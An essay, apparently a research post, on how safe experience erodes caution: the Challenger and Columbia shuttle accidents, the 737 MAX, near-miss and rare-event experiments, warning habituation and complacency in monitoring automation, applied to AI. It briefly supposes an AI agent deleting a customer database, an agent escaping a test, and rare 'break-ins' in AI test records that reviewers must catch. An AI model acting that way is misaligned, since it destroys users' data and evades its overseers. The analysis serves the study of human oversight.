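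According to *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Thiokol filed a problem report after flight 41-B and calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches (2.3 millimetres) of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had held about three times the motor's pressure. Headquarters therefore approved the next flight, accepting that some erosion might occur. The original standard was that gas should not touch the rings, but the working standard now allowed limited erosion, with a margin of about 5 per cent between the calculated maximum and the amount tested.

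In January 1985, flight 51-C launched with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far. For the first time, gas got past a primary ring in a joint between segments, and heat reached the backup ring. Thiokol concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable", and noted that cold made it more likely. The analysis filled 18 pages at an intermediate review, but managers had cut it to a chart or two by the time it reached headquarters. The shortened version left out the cold and relied partly on the backup ring, which NASA had officially stopped counting on two years earlier because the joint could bend away from it.

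In June 1985, engineers took apart the left nozzle from space shuttle flight 51-B and found that its primary O-ring had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the "maximum possible". The ring had never sealed, and gas had begun to erode the backup ring. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, imposed a launch constraint that was supposed to hold until engineers had fixed the problem or shown that it would not happen again, but he then waived it for six flights in a row.

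Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the booster's O-rings to check for leaks. At low pressure, the putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing, so NASA raised the pressure. But the air also blew holes in the putty, which directed jets of hot gas at the rings during launch. The nozzle joints were damaged on 12 per cent of flights at the lowest test pressure and 88 per cent at the highest. Vaughan says the engineers knew the new procedure would increase erosion but accepted this because they still believed a backup ring would hold. When erosion appeared on flight after flight, they took it as a sign that they understood the joint.

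Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked Mulloy why one badly wrong prediction had not made him doubt the others. He answered that technicians already tested the joints between segments at the higher pressure, so the tests would have caught any ring there that could not seal. This explained the bad ring on 51-B but not the rest of the damage. In October, erosion on 61-A reached 0.075 inches, more than the 0.070 that a revised model had given as the maximum. Managers reported it as within previous experience, which by then included a ring that had failed. Another commissioner suggested to Mulloy that NASA's limits had gone up along with the damage, and he agreed that this was true for the failed ring.

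The damage didn't grow steadily, as the table shows, which made the drift harder to see. Vaughan describes three ways the pattern of information misled people. Signals were *mixed* when good flights followed a bad one, as when the two flights after 41-D came back with no erosion and a fix seemed to have worked. They were *weak* when the cause looked like a freak event, as the cold before 51-C did. They became *routine* when they appeared so often that they looked normal.

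On the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. The managers had compared the temperatures of only the flights that had damage, and saw no pattern. The Commission later included the flights without damage. Counting only joints between segments, three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above had damaged rings, compared with all four flights at 63°F or below. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F.

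### Feynman's appendix

Feynman, who sat on the Commission, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to be lost on a flight. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

Twenty-four safe flights could not settle this disagreement. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights was about 79 per cent. Under the method behind the rule of three, that record rules out only failure rates above about 12 per cent. Feynman thought the history of other rockets was a better guide. About 1 in 25 solid-fuel rocket flights had failed (121 of nearly 2,900). He thought great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

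Feynman complained that the reviews' criteria gradually became less strict, because managers treated having flown with a risk before as an argument for accepting it again. He compared this to Russian roulette. The comparison is a little unfair to NASA, since nobody knew the shuttle's failure rate the way a player knows the odds, and each safe flight was slight evidence that the rate was low. But Feynman's main point was that a past escape doesn't guarantee the next flight will be safe unless engineers fully understand why the escape happened, and nobody could explain why the damage to the rings varied from flight to flight.

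Feynman was especially scathing about officials' claim of a "safety factor of three". They made the claim because erosion had reached a third of the ring's radius, and in a test a ring had failed only when technicians cut it a full radius deep. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beams crack a third of the way through under an ordinary load. He argued that such a bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because its engineers designed the beams not to crack.

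### Worried engineers and lower standards

Many of the people closest to the O-rings were becoming more alarmed. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in a memo that a flight and its crew could be lost if the failure on 51-B happened in a joint between segments. Thiokol set up a task force to fix the joint. In October another engineer, Robert Ebeling, began a report on the task force's delays with the word "HELP!", and he later told its members that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had solved the problem. Engineers also stayed vigilant in one sense, because they kept taking the boosters apart and measuring the rings, but the standard for launching fell. According to Vaughan, the same engineers who were privately worried kept recommending in formal reviews that NASA fly.

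Bureaucratic reasons also kept the O-ring problem out of Challenger's review. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although the task force hadn't solved it. Asked why, the engineer who wrote the request said, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, NASA staff marked the problem closed, which Mulloy said was a mistake, so nobody raised it in the review as an open constraint.

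The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risks apparently because they "got away with it last time". Vaughan began with the popular view that managers under pressure had knowingly broken safety rules, but gave it up when she found that they had followed every launch rule. She points out that they could have launched that afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F. Managers who cared only about the schedule but believed the morning launch was dangerous could have waited until then. The afternoon would still have been colder than the engineers' limit, but the decision not to wait suggests that the managers sincerely thought it was safe to fly.

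Schedule pressure, along with safe flights, contributed to the belief that the space shuttle's boosters were safe. NASA had sold the shuttle to Congress as a kind of bus that would largely pay for itself, and after the fourth flight it declared the shuttle operational, which implied that testing was over. Vaughan says that as long as engineers had figures showing that the boosters were safe, they couldn't interrupt the schedule to find out why the O-rings were eroding. Those figures came from the record of safe flights, and the schedule discouraged people from questioning them. In such a case it is hard to say how much of the blame belongs to the safe record and how much to the schedule.

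The people who gave the final approval, by contrast, can't have got used to the danger, because they hardly knew about it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* describes them as unaware of the recent trouble with the rings and of Thiokol's first written advice against launching in the cold.

### Columbia

In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth. A piece of insulating foam had come off its fuel tank during launch and damaged its heat protection. The shuttle's designers had not allowed for foam to come off, but it had repeatedly done so on earlier flights, and the damaged shuttles had still returned. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an online course text on accidents, describes how NASA came to see the foam losses as a maintenance issue rather than a flight safety issue.

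Vaughan, who worked on the staff of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, argues in *System Effects* that NASA repeated the history of the O-rings, as each safe return strengthened the belief that foam was no threat. A few days after the accident, the shuttle programme manager held up a large piece of foam and doubted that it could have been the cause. "We were comfortable with it," he said. The Board listed "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices" among the accident's organisational causes.

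Columbia is better evidence than Challenger on whether safe experience makes people less careful, because NASA had already committed to being more careful after Challenger. It had promised to always treat the shuttle as an experimental vehicle and to put safety ahead of the schedule. It had also increased its safety staff and set up better records of anomalies. Over the following years, NASA cut its safety staff again and passed more of the work to contractors, and its records of trends got worse. Vaughan writes that the growing number of safe missions revived the belief that the shuttle was operational rather than experimental, which made the cuts seem reasonable. Many people at NASA also thought the reforms had made it a different agency, and saw no parallel with Challenger even after the Columbia accident.

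However, Congress and the White House had meanwhile cut NASA's budget and given it a space station to build, and Vaughan says it is impossible to know how much of the decline was due to forgetting. She also warns that people who know the outcome notice the reforms that failed and overlook the mistakes reforms prevented.

### Three Mile Island, the 737 MAX and other industries

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on AI companies but also apply Vaughan's idea to two disasters outside NASA.

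At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open in March 1979 and part of the reactor core melted. For years, operators there had improvised around small faults without reporting or analysing them, until the workarounds became normal practice, much as people at NASA had grown used to departures from procedure. But the operators also faced contradictory instruments and a combination of faults that nobody had trained them for. The usual explanation of the accident comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some failures are bound to happen in systems so complicated and tightly connected that small faults combine in unforeseen ways. Barkett and colleagues think this explanation is compatible with one based on the gradual acceptance of workarounds. But they describe no equivalent of the NASA reviews, in which officials repeatedly examined one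 particular danger and accepted a little more of it. If Perrow is right, greater care over each small fault might not have prevented the accident.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a better fit, though in a different way. Boeing put larger engines on an old airframe and added software called MCAS to compensate for the changed handling. MCAS was at first meant for rare situations, but during development Boeing gave it more power over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor. Each change was judged acceptable. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after that sensor failed and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down.

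The 737 MAX inherited trust from earlier 737s and from Boeing's long relationship with the US aviation regulator, the FAA, although it differed from the older planes in a way that mattered. Nobody had spent years getting used to MCAS faults. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis on the FAA's behalf, and a congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers. People had come to rely on decades of success instead of checking. Money also played an obvious part, since a new certificate would have meant expensive simulator training for Boeing's customers.

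Drift can also happen without engineers. In 2012 the captain of the cruise ship Costa Concordia took it off course to pass close to an Italian island, and it crashed, killing 32 people. Such "salutes," in which ships passed close to shore and sounded their horns, were common, and the island's mayor had written to thank another of the company's captains for the spectacle.

This kind of drift is not peculiar to NASA. Barkett and colleagues cite Sedlar and colleagues' 2023 systematic review of 33 studies, which found it in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But researchers who study normalization of deviance will mostly choose places where they expect to find it, so we can't use the review to estimate how common it is or how often it ends in disaster.

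### What the disasters leave out

Finding accepted warning signs in most disasters doesn't show that accepting them causes disasters, because accident investigators study only organisations where something terrible happened. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 organisations accept departures from their standards and 100 never do. If one in a hundred in each group has a disaster, investigators will find accepted warning signs in nine of the ten disasters, even though accepting them made no difference. NASA's managers made the same kind of mistake the night before the Challenger launch, when they looked only at flights with O-ring damage and missed the effect of the cold.

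Nobody has counted the organisations that accepted anomalies and came to no harm. *Rasmussen and practical drift* gives the objections of two safety researchers who think there are many such organisations. Sidney Dekker argues that there may be as many departures from procedure before safe outcomes as before accidents, and that an investigator with hindsight can always find one to blame. Erik Hollnagel goes further, saying that drift is normally "a drift to success", in which people gradually learn to handle situations the rules did not cover.

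NASA's history gives them some support. Vaughan says every shuttle mission had anomalies on many parts, so problems were normal and a new one didn't stand out. If managers had grounded the fleet for every departure from the design, it would hardly have flown, and most of the departures they accepted did not kill anyone.

Challenger is still better evidence than the hypothetical disasters in my arithmetic, because the same kind of damage that managers had accepted killed the crew. It shows how accepting warning signs can lead to disaster. Barkett and colleagues say their own cases establish how drift works, "not how often" it ends in failure.

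Some of the warnings were also clear without hindsight. The cold was easy to dismiss in early 1985, but erosion reached 0.171 inches against a predicted maximum of 0.090, so the prediction had plainly failed. This suggests a way to tell Hollnagel's kind of drift from Vaughan's before anyone gets hurt. People who have learned why a departure is harmless should be able to predict the next measurement, and should go back to the original standard if their prediction is wrong.

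### Organisations that became more careful

The shuttle programme did learn from experience in places. Feynman found that its main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half and three in the second. Engineers had studied the faults on test rigs and apparently fixed many of them. According to Vaughan, NASA always stopped flying to fix a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct. The dangers that persisted were ambiguous ones that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

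Even for the engines, though, NASA loosened its rules. At first, two sample engines had to run without failure for twice as long as NASA wanted to certify. When cracks turned up in turbine blades, NASA dropped the doubling and set the limit at the running time when the earliest known cracks had appeared. It also stopped counting a cracked blade as a failure unless the blade broke completely.

The Apollo moon programme became more careful only after a fire killed three astronauts in a ground test in January 1967. NASA flew no crew for more than a year and a half while it redesigned the capsule to have a hatch that opened quickly and less material that could burn. NASA had flown its earlier capsules with pure oxygen in the cabin and had no fire, and that safe record may well have encouraged the practice that made the 1967 fire so deadly. Apollo also had more money to work with. Vaughan says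 that Congress gave it a blank cheque, whereas the shuttle's managers had to earn their money by keeping to a schedule.

Commercial aviation is the stronger counterexample, because flying has become far safer over many decades of mostly uneventful flights. One difference is that airlines fly often enough to produce a steady supply of small failures to learn from, while NASA had 24 flights. Another is that, in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents independently of both the regulator and the industry, and publishes its findings in full. By contrast, top NASA officials relied on the booster team for information about the boosters, and that team had already accepted the risk.

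Aviation also collects reports of mistakes that did no harm. Through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which Barkett and colleagues recommend as a model, people can report an incident anonymously and without blame, and analysts look for weaknesses in the system. A pilot who drifts to the wrong altitude and corrects it in time has little reason not to report it. If pilots at many airlines report the same slip, analysts with no stake in calling it normal can see the pattern. By contrast, the Commission found that NASA's system for tracking anomalies followed up only problems outside previous experience, so a problem could drop out of the system by happening often.

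After Columbia, NASA set up an engineering and safety centre to recheck recurring anomalies that earlier reviews had judged harmless. Vaughan doubted whether the centre would have the power to overturn those judgments while the pressure to fly continued.

Reporting's share of aviation's improvement is hard to determine, since engines, navigation and training improved at the same time. Reporting also depends on people noticing that something has gone wrong, so it works well for a pilot's own slip but much less well for a flaw like the one in MCAS, which was in the software before any airline pilot had flown the aircraft.

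## Experiments on near misses, rare events and repeated warnings

Accident investigators work backwards from a disaster, so they can't tell how careful people would have been without the earlier lucky escapes. Experimenters can put two groups in the same dangerous situation, tell only one about a lucky escape, and see which takes more risks.

### Near misses

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by chance, depending on the version of the story. Participants rated the manager about the same after the lucky escape as after the success, and clearly lower after the failure. The NASA staff showed the same pattern, although the paper came out five years after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

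A rating doesn't show that anyone would act differently, so Dillon and Tinsley also ran a simulation in which participants planned the daily operations of a rover whose wheels could be damaged. Everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier course more often because the risk felt lower to them.

Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggested that people felt safer after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. The researchers had considered whether people were being sensible, since a machine that has come through trouble before may be sturdier than its failure data suggest. They speculated that the feeling of safety comes from association, while the estimate comes from applying rules. If so, someone could give the same odds of a disaster as last year and still take fewer precautions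 against it, and a survey that measured only the odds people gave would not detect the change.

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) studied hurricanes rather than spacecraft in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, members of the public and professional risk experts chose how much flood insurance to buy. Those who had had a near miss chose less than the others, and sometimes none. People who had previously escaped by chance were also less willing to evacuate from a hurricane. The experts showed the same pattern as the public.

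People can reasonably worry a little less after a harmless storm. Suppose a homeowner is new to a town and thinks a big storm has either a 10 per cent or a 30 per cent chance of flooding her house. She considers the two equally likely, so her overall estimate is 20 per cent. If all she learns from the next big storm is that the house stayed dry, her estimate should fall to about 19 per cent.

Suppose she also remembers that the water filled the street and stopped at her doorstep. If such a close call is three times as likely in the more dangerous case, her estimate should rise to 25 per cent. The storm should therefore make her slightly less worried if she counts only the dry house, but noticeably more worried if she also counts the flooded street.

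Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people's choices after a near miss depend on how they interpret it. People who saw it as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The scenarios involved evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

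Dillon's *Close encounters* calls a near miss "resilient" when people conclude that the house or system can take it, and "vulnerable" when they see that it nearly caused harm. Dillon says that visible damage, or a reminder of the harm that nearly happened, makes people more likely to see a near miss as vulnerable. If a tree falls in the garden during a storm, the house may seem lucky or well placed, but if it crushes the neighbour's car, people can see what it could have done to the bedroom. Dillon thinks that near misses work mainly through memory, by changing how dangerous the event feels, and that they mostly don't change how likely people think it is.

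She compared the two kinds of near miss with each other, so her results don't show that a frightening one makes people more careful than having no near miss at all. It may only remove the false comfort. *Interpreting near misses*, published by AIHA, an American association for workplace health specialists, says people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming.

This gives a fairly specific prediction about AI failures that do no lasting harm. Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's customer database and an engineer restores it from a backup within the hour. If the company announces only that it lost no data, most people will probably relax. If it adds that the backups had been off for a month until someone happened to switch them on that morning, people should worry, so the company has an obvious reason to leave that out.

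But if the backups had worked as designed, some reassurance would be justified, because a safeguard that holds gives people some evidence that it works. Tinsley and colleagues use "near miss" only for good outcomes that depended on chance, and their finding that people are too easily reassured applies to those. Outsiders often can't tell, though, whether a safeguard or luck prevented harm.

People also differ in how they interpret the same event. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal as a Psychological Trait* describes a scale, based on answers from 298 people, for measuring how far someone tends to see near misses as signs of resilience or vulnerability. Dillon says researchers have yet to study which interpretation prevails when people with different experiences decide together, as they do in companies and governments.

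An organisation may also fail to recognise a near miss. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, the researcher Madsen found that NASA recorded near misses better, and used them more to improve its work, when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of its projects. Columbia launched during a period of low near-miss reporting.

Most of these experiments use imaginary situations, and people facing real storms don't always behave the same way. The Association of American Universities describes a 2020 study in which Wong-Parodi and Garfin surveyed people in Florida and Texas who had been through major hurricanes. Respondents tended to see more risk in the coming season and to say they were taking steps to protect their homes. This is consistent with Dillon's findings, because a major hurricane usually does plenty of visible harm. It suggests that experience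 of a hazard calms people mainly when it is mild.

### Rare events learned by experience

People in near-miss experiments usually read a few sentences about past events. But most people learn about AI gradually, by using it, without anyone telling them how often it fails. Psychologists call choices based on this kind of learning decisions from experience, and compare them with decisions from description, where people read the odds first.

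Suppose you can have $3 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $4. The gamble is worth slightly more on average ($3.20), but when the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a similar choice to people in 1979, only 20 per cent took it. The 20 per cent chance of getting nothing put the others off. Barron and Erev (2003) gave people the same choice without describing it. Participants had to learn what two buttons on a screen paid by pressing them repeatedly. On average, they chose the gamble in 63 per cent of rounds.

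Barron and Erev's participants had made many choices and Kahneman and Tversky's only one, so repetition might have explained the difference. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) tested this in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* with 100 students at the Technion in Israel. Half read descriptions of the gambles. The other half could press each button as often as they liked to see the outcomes, without winning or losing anything, and then made one choice for real money. The six gambles paid in points worth two cents each, and 25 students in each half saw each gamble.

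| Gamble | Alternative | Rare outcome | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 for certain | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
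| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 4 | 64% | 44% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

The students who had sampled took the gamble much more often than those who had read the odds when the rare outcome was bad, and less often when it was good. The difference was statistically significant for every gamble except the 20 per cent chance of winning 4. Those who had read the odds chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while those who had sampled chose as if they were less likely.

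The gamble with a 10 per cent chance of losing 32 is the most like a dangerous technology. Twelve of the 25 samplers saw the loss less often than expected, and all twelve took the gamble. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected, six took it.

People gave rare events too little weight mainly because they stopped sampling early. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times, or about seven times per button, and 78 per cent of the samplers saw the rare outcome less often than expected. Students also gave more weight to recent draws. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75 per cent of the final choices, compared with 59 per cent for the first half. A rare event is seldom among the last few things that happened, so even people who have seen it give it too little weight.

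Small samples give the right failure rate on average, but they lead most people to underestimate rare failures. If 1 per cent of a machine's answers are badly wrong and each user looks at 50 answers, about 60 per cent of users (0.99⁵⁰) will never see a bad one. About 31 per cent will see exactly one, which makes the failure rate look like 2 per cent, twice the true rate. The remaining 9 per cent or so will see more than one and overestimate the rate by even more. The average of the users' estimates is exactly 1 per cent, but most users would say the machine never makes bad mistakes.

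If the failure instead occurs once in 10,000 answers, a user who looks at 1,000 answers has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. A million such users would see it about 100,000 times in total. Together they would have excellent evidence of the failure, but most of them would never have seen it and would learn of it only if somebody collected and published the cases.

Hertwig and colleagues give the example of the childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, after which about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure. Parents read that figure, but doctors have also seen many vaccinated children come to no harm. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has about a 93 per cent chance of never having seen a seizure, so she may find the parents' fears exaggerated. She may be right, since a risk this small can be worth taking. Someone who uses AI every day is more like the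 doctor, and someone who only reads about its dangers is more like the parents.

*Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience* objects to the standard comparison because the two groups differ in what they know as well as in how they learned it. A student who reads "10 per cent chance of losing 32" knows that the loss exists. One who presses a button seven times and sees only zeros doesn't know that, and so can hardly be playing down the risk. In that case much of the effect comes from ignorance, which more information would remove.

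Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined the experiments that let people sample gambles before choosing. They confirmed that people choose differently when they learn the odds from experience rather than from a description, though the size of the difference depended on the kind of gamble. Small samples were the largest cause, which supports the objection. But a difference remained even when people's samples closely matched the true odds, so ignorance of the odds doesn't account for all of it.

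The experiments also have limits. Hertwig and colleagues defined rare as a probability of 20 per cent or less, and the rarest outcome in their study had a 1 in 40 chance. The stakes were tiny, since losing 32 points cost 64 cents. Choosing that gamble over the certain loss cost an average of 0.2 points, less than half a cent, so students had little reason to keep sampling. People might sample much more when more is at stake. Researchers have repeated the design many times, though, and *Description- versus experience-based choice* gives medians of between 11 and 33 samples.

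### Repeated warnings

According to AIHA's article, near misses look to most people like false alarms until something bad happens. Real alarms can lose their effect in a similar way. Most computer users have clicked through a security warning without reading it. To find out why, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings repeatedly. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply at the second showing and kept falling after that. This is habituation in the strict sense, because the response weakened before anyone had learned whether the warnings were true.

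The team also tested "polymorphic" warnings, which changed their appearance each time they were shown, and people's responses to these declined less. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to follow people over a working week. Attention to the warnings declined over the week but partly recovered from one day to the next.

They then ran a three-week experiment on people's own phones, where warnings appeared as users installed apps that asked for access to private information. People heeded the ordinary warnings less and less. Those who got warnings that varied in appearance also became less careful, but much more slowly, and were still heeding most of the warnings at the end. The phone experiment is the more useful of the two for judging vigilance because it recorded what people did instead of where they looked.

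Varying the design won't help much if people have learned that the warnings are usually wrong, because a new colour doesn't make a warning more likely to be true. Suppose that, for a family, staying upstairs in a real tornado is 50 times as bad as the trouble of going to the basement. If one tornado warning in ten comes true, ignoring a warning is on average 5 times as bad as going down, so they should go down. If only one in a hundred comes true, ignoring it is on average half as bad, and they can reasonably stay upstairs.

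LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested in the laboratory how false alarms affect people's responses to warnings. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice, using a temperature forecast and advice from a computer. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night brought a large penalty. Participants made worse decisions when false alarms were either very common or very rare. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference, but adding the probability of freezing to the forecast led participants to follow the advice more and make better decisions.

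Outside the laboratory, *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States with different rates of false tornado warnings. After adjusting for other differences, it found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common. The study is strong evidence because it counts deaths and injuries, but it can't show directly that the victims had stopped believing the warnings. Places with many false alarms might also differ in ways the researchers didn't measure.

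Dow and Cutter (1998), as described by Dillon, provide a counterexample in their work on two hurricanes that threatened the south-eastern United States in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran came later that year, the needless evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions, and Dow and Cutter found no evidence that people had stopped heeding warnings. One false alarm may not be enough to make people distrust the next one. People could also see that Bertha was real and had hit their neighbours, which makes it closer to a vulnerable near miss than to a false alarm.

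### From storms to AI

In Hertwig's experiment, each button's payout odds never changed. But if AI becomes more hazardous with each generation, as in the doubling example, giving extra weight to recent events makes sense, provided that small failures also become more common.

The students also sampled separately, so some of them saw the big loss and the rest could in principle have learned from them. Similarly, users who suffer a leak of private data can tell others. But before a catastrophe that affects everyone, people are all like students who have seen only zeros, so sharing their experiences doesn't help.

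Books, films and public statements do describe such a catastrophe, which complicates the prediction. In the experiments, people gave a rare outcome too much weight when they read about it and too little when they learned about it from experience. Both effects can occur in the same person, who might tell a pollster that AI could destroy humanity and still paste AI-written code into her company's website without reading it. So the experiments suggest that people may become less careful as they use AI, even if they remain alarmed about it. But the descriptions in these experiments included a probability, and there is no agreed figure for an AI catastrophe, so it isn't clear how much weight people would give it.

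Near misses with AI may also be harder to interpret. The homeowner with water at her doorstep knows what a flooded house looks like, so she can easily imagine the disaster she avoided. When an AI agent escapes from a test and someone stops it, people disagree about what harm, if any, it almost caused. The experiments suggest that most people will then take reassurance from the fact that nothing terrible happened. Stefan Schubert's argument about oil spills suggests the opposite, since a strange and growing danger may frighten people more than a familiar one. The hurricane experiments can't show which is right, because all the participants understood the hazard.

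The evidence on security warnings applies best to small notices that people see all the time, such as the line under a chatbot's answers saying that it can make mistakes. It applies less well to warnings of catastrophe, which most people hear only now and then, from different speakers and in different words. People probably habituate to these warnings less, but are more likely to distrust them. A tornado warning can be checked within the hour, but a warning that AI could become uncontrollable within decades can't, so each year without a catastrophe can make it look like a false alarm even though the period it covers hasn't ended.

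Giving people a probability was the remedy that worked in LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment. A warning that there is a 5 per cent chance of a certain kind of AI accident by a certain date isn't refuted if the accident doesn't happen, and people can judge such warnings by checking a run of similar forecasts against what happened. But the participants, who were deciding whether to salt roads, saw forecasts for many nights and could learn whether to trust them. For a disaster that has never occurred, people can check forecasts of smaller accidents, but must then decide how far the forecaster's skill carries over to the large one.

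## Experiments on people who monitor reliable machines

Many people who work with AI have to monitor its work and step in when it goes wrong, as a programmer does when she reviews code that an AI wrote. Psychologists have studied this kind of job for decades, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms, because pilots had to monitor autopilots long before office workers had to monitor chatbots.

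### Why rare failures are hard to catch

People find it exhausting to watch for something that hardly ever happens. Grier et al. (2003) cite research in which people's mood worsened during a long watch, and they became more restless and tired and had more headaches. One explanation for missed signals is that a dull task makes people stop thinking about what they are doing. Grier et al. favour another, that prolonged, effortful attention uses up a limited capacity. If they are right, shorter shifts should help more than telling people to concentrate, since concentrating is what wears them out.

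In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people who search pictures for a target miss it much more often when it is rarely there than when it is there half the time. These people had no machine to trust too much, but they had learned that the answer was nearly always "nothing here". Serious incidents in AI test records are far rarer than the targets in that study. At the rate Anthropic found in its own test runs, a reviewer would read about 47,000 records for each break-in.

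Airport screeners so rarely see a real weapon that they can come to expect never to find one. To partly counter this, the software on some X-ray machines inserts pictures of weapons into images of real luggage and tells screeners afterwards whether they spotted them. If one bag in 100,000 contains a real weapon and the software adds a fake one to one bag in 100, targets appear about 1,000 times as often.

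Her supervisor can also use the planted images to measure how good she is. If she finds 45 of 50, her catch rate is about 90 per cent. Testing her on 50 real weapons would take about five million bags. Because real weapons are so rare, it is harder to know how much the practice improves her search for them. Planted images can only resemble weapons that somebody has already thought of. Similarly, a software company could slip known bugs into AI-written code to see whether its reviewers catch them, but it couldn't plant a kind of sabotage that nobody had imagined.

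### Complacency in simulated cockpits

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on complacency. Forty people used a simple flight simulator in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the aircraft's gauges for malfunctions. The system sometimes missed malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch. For some people the system's reliability stayed the same, either low or high. For the others it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

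After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant system were catching substantially fewer of its failures than those with the changing one. The researchers concluded that constant reliability had made them complacent. But when people only had to watch the gauges, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability changed.

So people could still notice failures, but they noticed fewer when steering and fuel competed for their attention. An office worker who uses AI to get through more work is in roughly the same situation. She spends the time she saves by not writing a report on other tasks, which then compete with checking the report.

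The comparison between constant and changing systems is more encouraging. If people watch a machine more closely when they can't predict how well it will do, frequent new models with different strengths might keep users attentive. But participants in the changing condition saw both good and bad periods within the same session, whereas a user who switches to a new model may see only a long good period.

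Even the more reliable system in such experiments fails far more often than most people would accept in a real aircraft. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested reliability closer to real life. Their participants also flew a simulator by hand while watching displays for failures, and had to detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic reliability severely impaired monitoring. As reliability rose, people trusted the system more and monitored it less well, and they did worst on the most demanding displays.

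They also got worse with experience. This is close to a direct test of whether safe experience makes people less careful, because the same people kept using a system that almost never failed. Bailey (2004) reports that monitoring of highly reliable systems kept declining as people used them more. That dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, covers what appear to be the same two studies. People who said they trusted automation, felt confident in it and used it often were also worse monitors overall.

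But three sessions are a short time. The decline might level off, or people might start watching closely again after the first failure that hurts them. The decline may also reflect calibrated trust, if people watched closely at first and relaxed as they learned how reliable the system was.

Not every experiment has found that automation makes people worse at monitoring. In a simulation of air traffic control, researchers expected people with a computer that spotted possible collisions to be less alert than people without one, and to miss more of the collisions that the computer overlooked. The results did not support these predictions.

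### Experts, training and attention

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, explains complacency mainly as a shift of attention from the automated task to other tasks, which fits the flight simulator results. The review connects complacency with *automation bias*, which leads people into two kinds of error when a decision aid is imperfect. An omission error is overlooking a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a programmer misses a security hole that the AI reviewer didn't mention. A commission error is following bad advice, such as installing a faulty fix that the AI recommends.

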